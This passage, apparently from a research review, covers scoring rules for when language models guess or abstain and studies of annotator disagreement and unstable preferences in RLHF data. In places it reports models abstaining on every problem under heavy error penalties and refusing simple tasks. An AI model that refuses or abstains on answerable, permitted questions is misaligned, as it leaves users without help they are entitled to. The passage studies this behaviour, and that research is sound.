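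The earlier calculation supports their rule when errors are harmless. Suppose 60% of users mean the 2016 film and the model can name only that film's cast. Answering is worth 0.6. Asking is worth 0.5, because the question subtracts 0.1 for every user and those who mean the older film still get no answer. If a wrong answer subtracts L, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4L, while asking and then answering "I don't know" to the other 40% is still worth 0.5. Asking is therefore better once L exceeds 0.25, provided the model has learned that the older film exists. It could also answer "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson", which avoids both the question and the error.

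### When an abstention beats a guess

Abstentions, which Pasch counted as technical refusals, also do poorly in Arena votes. Those votes don't show how many of the preferred answers were correct, and a visitor who needed the answer may not have been able to tell whether it was right.

Whether to guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how bad an error would be. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model is right with probability q, the average value of answering is

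q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should guess only when its probability of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty for errors, it should always guess. The threshold is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3, and 90% when L = 9.

Tests that count only right answers set L to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who may guess on hard exam questions because a blank earns nothing. It proposes stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can abstain when that would score better.

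In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that stating the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect on the models they tested. They told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, and more than 10% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

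### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward. On a set of hard mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with no penalty was right 88.6% of the time and wrong 11.4%, and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it was right 87.6% of the time and wrong 6.25%. It lost about one right answer for every five errors it avoided, which is worthwhile at almost any value of L.

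With a penalty of 10, the model was wrong on 2.75% of problems, but it abstained on 34% and got about 63% right. Compared with the model trained at a penalty of 1, it got roughly seven fewer right answers for each additional error it avoided. It is the better choice only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

A large penalty can also make a model abstain on everything, as happened in the same study to a smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examined how large the penalty must be for this to happen. Before training, their model solved about 70% of grade-school maths problems. The formula implies that if the model had to treat all problems alike, abstaining would become the better policy at a penalty of about 2.3. The model still answered at a penalty of about 3 but abstained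 on everything at about 9. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that a model can keep answering slightly beyond the predicted point because its accuracy improves during training.

The collapse doesn't maximize even the reward used in training, because with a penalty of 9, a model should still answer the problems it is more than 90% likely to get right. But in this kind of training, the model learns from comparisons between several responses to the same prompt. Once all of them abstain, they earn the same reward, so the model can't learn that answering an easy problem would have been better.

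*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats this as a general hazard of penalising errors. It favours a remedy similar to rewarding the model for the accuracy of both its answer and its stated confidence. For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates beforehand how often the model gets each question right. It gives a larger reward for abstaining where that rate is low, and adjusts the reward if the model abstains more than expected.

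### One model for different penalties

Training a separate model for each penalty would be impractical for a general chatbot, whose users ask about both trivia and medicine. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on several penalties and stated in the prompt the penalty that applied, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately.

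*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to how the training algorithm scales rewards. The algorithm takes the rewards for a group of responses, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half abstain. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are −1 and 0, and with a penalty of 9 they are −9 and 0. After scaling, both pairs become −1 and +1. The model receives the same signal whatever the penalty, so training does little to teach it to follow the penalty stated in the prompt.

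He and colleagues removed the division and rescaled the rewards so that large penalties would not dominate. They specified the penalty as a target accuracy, which the formula above converts to L. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. It missed the target by the most on obscure facts and did much better in mathematics.

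A model that abstains often isn't necessarily following such a rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction. The models hardly used the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

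Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four leading models in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to abstain when it could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took two-answer questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models were then right about 66% of the time, well above the 50% expected from chance. The paper calls the original abstentions a bias. But 66% is above the threshold for answering when the penalty for an error is 1 and below it when the penalty is 3, so whether the models should have answered depends on the penalty.

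### Who sets the penalty?

Researchers have penalized "I don't know" quite differently. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model on a mixture of ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, such as a question that asks for x² + y without defining y. On an ordinary question, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7.

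This scheme penalizes a false claim of ignorance more than a wrong answer, so a model that can't work out the answer still scores better on average by guessing, unless it estimates that the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. Under the full penalty, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for false ignorance, abstention reached 82.4%, but the model also claimed ignorance on 36.2% of ordinary questions, compared with 20.4% under the full penalty. Which version is better depends on how one weighs answering unanswerable questions against claiming ignorance on ordinary ones.

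Unlike these experiments, preference labels don't specify a penalty for wrong answers, but training on them still implies one. Suppose annotators can check every fact and always prefer a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. If a model's guesses on some kind of question are right 60% of the time, guessing wins 60% of comparisons against abstaining. A reward model that can't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones will then score guessing higher. It will do so whenever guesses are right more than half the time, which is the correct rule only if L is 1.

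The same threshold would apply to a question about a film and a question about a drug dose, even if every annotator thought dose errors were far worse. If annotators failed to notice some errors, the implied penalty would be lower still. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%. Annotators could convey part of that difference by marking a strong preference against wrong answers about doses, but developers usually discard preference strength before training.

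## How often do annotators disagree about such pairs, and over what?

Annotators often choose opposite responses to the same prompt, but most public preference datasets give only one label per pair, which hides the disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025), Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and examined where and why annotators disagreed.

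### How many pairs divide annotators?

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each MultiPref pair had four annotators, two of them experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each of HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs had three to five annotators, and Zhang and colleagues derived the annotators' preferences from separate ratings.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. If three annotators slightly prefer a refusal and the fourth slightly prefers an answer, the pair doesn't count, but it does if the fourth significantly prefers the answer. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Among the pairs set aside for testing, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it in 74 of 500 from MultiPref and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2.

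The gap between 39% and 24% may come from how the data was collected rather than from more varied tastes among MultiPref's annotators. HelpSteer2 had fewer annotators per pair on average, so there were fewer chances for someone to dissent. The rating format may also matter. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs, two students per pair, both by comparing the responses directly and by rating each response separately. The two students preferred opposite responses on 19% of pairs when they compared them directly, and on 14% when the preference came from separate ratings.

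Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means annotators agreed no more than they would if their labels were shuffled at random among the pairs. Larger disagreements count for more. On a five-point scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", labels one step apart add 1 to the disagreement, while labels at opposite ends add 16.

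Annotators disagreed about 27% less than they would have by chance in MultiPref (kappa = 0.268) and about 39% less in HelpSteer2 (kappa = 0.389). Both kappas are low. Annotators may disagree because they hold different views, but they may also label responses inconsistently when they see little difference between them, and about a quarter of the MultiPref labels that *ResponseRank* used were ties.

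### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to test how consistently they could apply the list. The table gives each cause's share of the diverging pairs.

| Class | Cause | Example prompt | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
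| Task | Underspecification | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | Is a gold or silver necklace a better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Write a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | What are acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet? | 16% | 0% |
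| Refusals | Capabilities | Work out a sum with oddly spelled numbers | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answer against refusal | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refusal against refusal | Why are Latinos privileged? | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | Find a generator of a group in number theory | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. The four rows on refusals also overlap because safety and capabilities are reasons for refusing, while the other two rows describe which kinds of response the annotators compared. For example, the pet pair is listed under safety but also compares a refusal with an answer.

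For HelpSteer2, the refusals add up to 4% whether sorted by reason or by kind of pair. For MultiPref, they add up to 20% by reason but 25% by kind of pair, so the 5% for pairs of an answer and a refusal may leave out some that belong there.

Style is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. Underspecified tasks and refusals are the sources closest to disagreement about strategy. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed more often when both responses were refusals than when only one was.

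These percentages are shares of all disagreements, so they don't show how often annotators disagree about a particular kind of pair. If annotators diverge on 39% of MultiPref pairs, and 5% of those pairs set an answer against a refusal, then disagreements of this kind make up about 2% of the dataset. How often annotators disagree when one response answers and the other refuses depends on how common such pairs are, and we can't tell that from the table. Annotators would diverge on about two thirds of these pairs if they made up 3% of the dataset, but only about a tenth if they made up 20%.

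The samples are also small. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes of each disagreement, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. They inferred the causes from the responses and labels, without interviewing the annotators.

HelpSteer2's annotators had far fewer refusals to judge than MultiPref's, so the zeros for HelpSteer2 don't show that its annotators agreed about safety. Over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and its annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset built to test harmlessness.

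### What each side might value

One response to the PostgreSQL prompt speaks as the server and describes itself as robust and scalable. The other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Someone who wants a playful explanation of databases could reasonably prefer the first, while someone who wants to practise queries would prefer the second. Both responses use the same strategy of guessing what the user means, as GPT-4 and Gemini did with the football prompt. This seems typical of the underspecified pairs, in which Zhang and colleagues say the two responses address different valid interpretations. The 20% and 22% are therefore weak evidence of how annotators judge a guess against a clarifying question.

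For the video game prompt, one model apologised and refused, while the other called the question fascinating and discussed it. An annotator who preferred the answer may have had in mind the many games and novels about revolutions. One who preferred the refusal may have worried that a plausible plot would also serve as advice, or felt that an AI should stay away from political violence.

Both responses to the question about Latinos reject its premise, but calling them both refusals hides how they differ. One observes that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other apologises and tells the user that Latinos are not privileged. An annotator might prefer the first because it engages with the user without rebuking them, or the second because it clearly says the premise is wrong.

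One model replied that it could not evaluate "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", and the other offered a possible interpretation. Most people can see that the answer is 20, so the refusal looks like a plain failure. But if the other model had given a wrong number, an annotator might reasonably have preferred the refusal.

### Rules that annotators seem to follow

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer annotators' reasons from their labels. They used DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in 350 conversations with provocative users. For each annotator, the team trained a small set of rules to predict the labels from features of the conversation, such as whether the chatbot changed the subject. They then compared these rules with ones learned from safety experts' labels.

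The task was to judge the model's response, but some annotators mistakenly labelled a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the model responded safely. Others labelled a response unsafe when the model changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. Still others objected when the model asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both kinds of response safe.

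The last two disagreements are about strategy. A follow-up question can help a model understand an ambiguous request, but it can also encourage a user to keep talking about something harmful. The instructions didn't settle which consideration should take priority, so Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to an unclear policy. They acknowledge that clarifying such a policy often means choosing between values. The rules are only a model of each annotator's behaviour, so an annotator whose choices fit a rule may have had a different reason for them.

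### Who disagrees about safety?

Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The model spoke warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to consider this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The researchers do not claim that age caused the difference.

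Raters' culture also seems to matter. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed eight datasets of safety judgements, grouping raters' countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. In six of the datasets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

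They then looked for items that only one of four broader cultural groups would probably judge unsafe. The groups were defined by whether a country's values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise economic and physical security or self-expression. About 10% of items in most of the datasets qualified. In a set of 990 chatbot conversations rated by people in the United States and India, 107 were unsafe only to the more traditional, security-minded group and 23 only to the more secular, self-expressive one.

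The 10% figure includes every item for which such a split was more likely than not. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability above 70%, the share fell to about 3%.

Group membership is also a weak predictor of any one person's ratings. On average, adding cultural zones to the demographic data explained only about 5% of the remaining variation between raters. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, found similarly weak effects when 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Heavy social media users and people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated, male and liberal participants lower ones. These and other personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

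A developer could therefore recruit annotators with the right mix of ages and nationalities and still miss much of the disagreement. However, these studies asked people whether a prompt, comment, image or response was harmful, and none had them choose between a refusal and an answer. People who agree about harm may still disagree about what a model should do.

### Mistakes or differences in outlook?

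Annotators may disagree about a pair because one of them misread something, missed an error or stopped paying attention, or because both judged carefully and wanted different things. Reward modelling usually treats disagreement as noise, on the assumption that one response is better and anyone who chose the other made a mistake.

The number of diverging pairs can't decide between these readings, because occasional slips produce many splits when several people judge each pair. Suppose annotators would all agree if they were careful, but each independently chooses the wrong response 10% of the time. Four annotators would then split on

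1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ ≈ 34%

of pairs, and three would split on 27%. These figures are close to the observed 39% and 24%, although the published rule also requires a significant preference. Slips at this rate would not explain the low kappas, though. If annotators had only two options and chose each equally often, a 10% slip rate would give a kappa of 0.64.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence that many disagreements are avoidable. Kappa for its helpfulness ratings was initially 0.465. The dataset's builder, Nvidia, and its contractor then clarified the guidelines, including how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. They also reviewed every annotation and removed annotators whom they considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the team dropped the samples with the largest remaining disagreements.

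Some of this improvement comes from how the team selected annotations. They kept only the three that agreed most on each sample, and in the end excluded about half of all annotations. This would raise agreement even if every excluded annotator had a sensible opinion, and Wang and colleagues note that some differences come from individual preferences. The published figures don't separate the effect of clearer guidelines from the effect of removing annotations that disagreed.

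Dsouza and Kovatchev's results also count against stable differences in outlook as the explanation for disagreement. Their annotators judged the same pairs in both formats, but the pairs with the largest disagreements in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those in the other. People with firmly opposed views should have disagreed over the same pairs each time. The format may have changed what annotators paid attention to, or some of them may have had no settled view.

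Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and how annotators interpreted unclear prompts. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers labelled only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Responses often differ in length even when annotators agree on which is better, so a difference in length may not be the cause of a disagreement. A comparison with pairs that annotators agreed on would show whether such differences are more common when they disagree.

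Careless clicking is unlikely to explain most of the disputes in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), which studied whether models' responses were culturally appropriate for Arabic speakers. Among the 50 most disputed cases, only a few had a rating that conflicted with the annotator's written rationale. In one of those few, a response to a parent who asked at what age a daughter could live with her boyfriend received two ratings of 1 and one of 5. The researchers also found no implausibly short rating times.

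*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reviewed unreliable preference labels and found that some were obvious mistakes, while others reflected open-ended prompts or annotators' different standards, including how much potential harm they would tolerate.

Two annotators may share the same values but disagree because they make different assumptions about what the user wants. Both might help a game designer and refuse someone planning violence, yet disagree about who probably sent the prompt. More information about the user could resolve their disagreement, even if neither made a mistake or changed their values.

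Whether a dissenting label is a mistake also depends on the annotator's instructions. The 3,603 annotators in five countries who contributed to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to rely solely on their own opinions. If one of them sincerely prefers a refusal, that label isn't wrong just because others prefer the answer. But if a guideline requires an answer, an annotator who chooses the refusal has made an error, even if the choice is sincere.

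### What merging the labels hides

A majority vote treats all these disagreements the same way, and its result can depend on whom the researchers recruited. One comment in Saakyan and colleagues' data attacks the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive group considered it offensive, but all five from a more traditional group did. A majority vote would label the comment not offensive, 8 to 5. If the group sizes had been reversed and everyone had voted with their group, the label would have been offensive.

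More elaborate methods of merging labels don't necessarily help. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024), in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that existing methods left contradictions in safety data and erased differences between people who belonged to different combinations of demographic groups. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on merged labels also lost information about disagreement, favouring one response about as decisively when annotators had diverged as when they had agreed.

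Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules learned from underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This would preserve objections that a majority vote discards. But these rules can only make a response count as more unsafe, so a group that found the majority too cautious could not change the result.

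## Does a recorded choice show that the annotator had a preference?

Annotators who disagree with each other may each have a clear preference. It is less clear that an annotator had one if they choose differently when shown the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 (68%).

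The other 32% include ties as well as reversals, because participants could also call the responses about the same. Repeat agreement was 74% for the 46 pairs with a strong preference and 59% for the 29 with a slight one, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

If we ignore ties, at least two explanations fit the 68%. Participants may have had a favourite in every pair and chosen it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they may have had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chosen at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. Every label carries some information about what the person wants under the first explanation, but most labels carry none under the second.

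### Answering without a view

Survey researchers met this problem long before chatbots. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often barely related. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, traces the research that followed. Many respondents seem to have had no opinion, and researchers call the answers they gave *non-attitudes*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results can change greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

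Annotation tasks often don't let annotators say they have no preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct choices for the HelpSteer2 pairs and gave annotators no way to call two responses equally good, so that they would look harder for differences. This can bring out small preferences, but it also produces a label when the annotator has none. A tie button would only partly help, because "equally good" is itself a judgement, and someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should design firing circuits may not have formed one.

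### Preferences formed while choosing

People can also have relevant values without having already ranked the options. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question. Such a *constructed preference* can rest on good reasons, but which reasons come to mind depends on the wording, the order and the alternatives offered.

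The classic evidence is the preference reversal. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. A pair might be a 90% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $36, each worth $9 on average. People first chose a bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. They often chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

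Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that someone pricing a bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the odds, so the prize influences the price most. A choice between two bets has no natural starting point. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported preference reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino too.

Averaging many answers doesn't reveal which bet people prefer, because each way of asking shifts answers in its own direction rather than adding random variation that would average out. Slovic therefore asks in what sense a preference exists if equivalent ways of asking produce different orderings.

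People may also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot responses. On four of each person's 20 trials, Wu presented the rejected response on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. In 91% of these trials, they did not object. One participant chose a response that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet.

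Wu takes this as evidence that the preferences behind training data are unstable. But the swap came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary. Participants may have forgotten the wording or trusted the page, and 40% of them showed some awareness that something was wrong. The result is a stronger reason to distrust annotators' written justifications than to distrust their labels.

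### A refusal alone and beside an answer

Strategy pairs seem likely to produce reversals, because comparing two responses reveals things that are hard to see in either one alone. An annotator who reads only GPT-5's response to the fireworks prompt may rate it acceptable because its explanation is clear and its offer of help is sensible. Next to o3's complete circuit, the same response visibly lacks the figures and may look evasive. The annotator could therefore rate GPT-5's refusal higher when reading each response alone, and still choose o3's answer when reading them together.

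The comparison can also help the more cautious response. "Joe Burrow" looks like a complete answer until the annotator sees another response asking whether the user means soccer or the NFL. An "I don't know" might prompt an annotator to check a confident answer they would otherwise have accepted.

Judgments of partial compliance may depend especially on whether annotators see a response alone or next to another. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated partial compliance on its own and disliked it less than direct refusals, but a full answer alongside would have shown them what was missing. Direct refusals did badly both in those ratings and in Arena's side-by-side votes, so the format probably affects how much annotators penalize them more than whether they do.

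It isn't clear whether annotators should rate responses separately or compare them side by side. Most users see a single response, so separate ratings are closer to their experience. A side-by-side comparison shows the annotator more of what the model could have said, but it can draw attention to superficial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) told AI judges to assess only how well responses followed instructions. Assertive, wordy or flattering text changed their pairwise choices more often than their separate scores.

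### Ratings and choices for the same responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared separate ratings with direct choices on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early model. The two methods gave different results on 59% of pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced different winners on 14% of pairs.

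Even so, the ratings predicted the choices poorly. The two agreed on 41% of pairs, and about 33% would be expected by chance given how often each method produced ties. Different annotators did the rating and the choosing, so these figures combine the effect of the format with disagreement between people, and don't show how often any one person reversed a preference.

Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate both responses while viewing them together. For 58% of pairs, the resulting preference differed from the one based on separate ratings. This suggests that seeing the alternative affects ratings even when the scale stays the same, although some of the difference would probably have appeared if annotators had repeated the original task.

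Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement a year later. Their annotators rated two responses and then immediately chose between them. The correlation between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference was 0.90. The method favours agreement because people who have just rated two responses can choose the one they rated higher, and because the team averaged only the three most similar labels for each pair. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Annotators who rate two responses equally may therefore still have a small preference, which they report when asked directly.

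To isolate the effect of the format, a study would need to have the same people rate responses individually and later compare them. It would also need to repeat each task to measure how much people's answers vary when the format stays the same. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compared human and AI advice, used part of this design by having participants rate four responses one at a time and then rank them.

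The feedback format can affect which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca responses. They then measured how much each selection raised Alpaca's win rate against a stronger model.

| How people judged the results | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on choices |
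|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Separate ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

By direct choice, training on choices looks twice as effective. By separate ratings, it looks slightly worse.

The recorded strength of a preference may also depend on how annotators learned the task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that annotators at one contractor, Scale AI, gave strong preferences more often, while those at another, Translated, gave more slight ones. It suggests that Scale AI may train people to judge more decisively, but Translated's annotators worked on the multilingual part of the data, so the material differed too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) deliberately uses interface design and training to bring people's choices closer to the formula that a learning algorithm assumes.

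### Sorting real preferences from other responses

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotations into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. Each row shows one person's scores for the same response on different occasions.

| Kind | What the annotation reflects | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
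| Constructed preference | Whatever considerations came to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

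They propose four tests to tell these apart: whether a person gives the same judgement later, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, when the responses appear in reverse order, and across different items that involve the same value. These tests can't detect people who consistently answer a different question from the one intended. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass, even if the developer also meant "emotionally supportive".

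In PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (about 20%). Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings and thanks, which would explain why they classified every such case as a non-attitude. But the person who gave a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 might have been comparing it with other responses they had just seen.

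Two of the constructed preferences come close to judgements about strategy. In a reply about Kanye West, the model declined to take a position. In the other, it agreed to change the subject during a discussion of slavery, and the same person gave that reply scores of both 90 and 59. Either reply could seem tactful or evasive.

The second analysis compared PluriHarms ratings for seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, yet 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings for those three differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

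Some of these prompts are not clearly equivalent. In one pair, both ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them". Elsewhere, the paper treats an explicit safety purpose as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful, so an annotator who distinguished between the two could have been applying that principle.

Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The paper also reports that this moved mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale, but in its detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

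Annotators who were more consistent rated prompts as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would favour strict ones, whether or not their views were better formed. The paper leaves open whether this filtering would produce better reward models.

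PluriHarms measures the perceived harm of prompts, and the PRISM scores apply to single responses, so extending these results to pairs of responses that pursue different strategies is an inference. The inference is plausible when a pair raises similar questions about values, as the fireworks prompt does. But two concrete responses may be easier to judge than the harmfulness of a prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

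### Is a 75% preference good enough?

Preferences arguably don't need to be perfectly stable. Someone who chooses a refusal over an answer 75% of the time would then have a weak preference for the refusal, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible.

An annotator's choices can vary and still show a preference if the variation comes from considerations that matter. The annotator might sometimes think of the hobbyist planning a display and sometimes of the person planning an attack. If the refusal wins 75% of the time across a fair sample of these choices, the figure summarises how that person weighs the two concerns. Developers don't need to ask about every pair repeatedly, because a reward model can combine single labels from many similar pairs.

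Random choices by annotators with no preference narrow the preferred response's lead but don't, on average, reverse it. Suppose 40% of annotators have a firm view of a pair, and 60% of those prefer the refusal. If everyone else chooses at random, the refusal gets 24% + 30% = 54% of the votes, down from 60% if only those with a firm view voted.

The reply fails when people without a view lean the same way for an irrelevant reason. If 70% of them choose the answer because it is longer, the refusal gets only 24% + 18% = 42%, and more such votes would only make the wrong result look more certain. Such errors may be most harmful on close pairs. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs in a training set, reward models lost nearly all their signal, but they kept most of it when the reversed labels were on the clearest 30%.

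A figure of 75% can also result from the mix of formats used. Suppose an annotator always favours the refusal when rating responses separately, but only half the time when choosing between them directly. A developer who uses both formats equally will record 75%, and one who uses only direct choice will record 50%. Neither number is the annotator's underlying preference, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't show which format to trust.

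Even if a person consistently picks the same response 75% of the time, that rate doesn't show why they waver. They may be unsure who sent the prompt, in which case more information could resolve their doubt. Or they may fully understand both responses and find them incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either.

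## How do reward models and AI judges score these pairs?

A reward model gives every response a score, so it nearly always ranks one strategy above the other, even if the annotators who labeled its training data disagreed or had no settled preference. An AI judge is often allowed to declare a tie but usually picks a winner. Which strategy wins depends on the model, the prompt and the judge's instructions.

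### Five strategies and a stated motive

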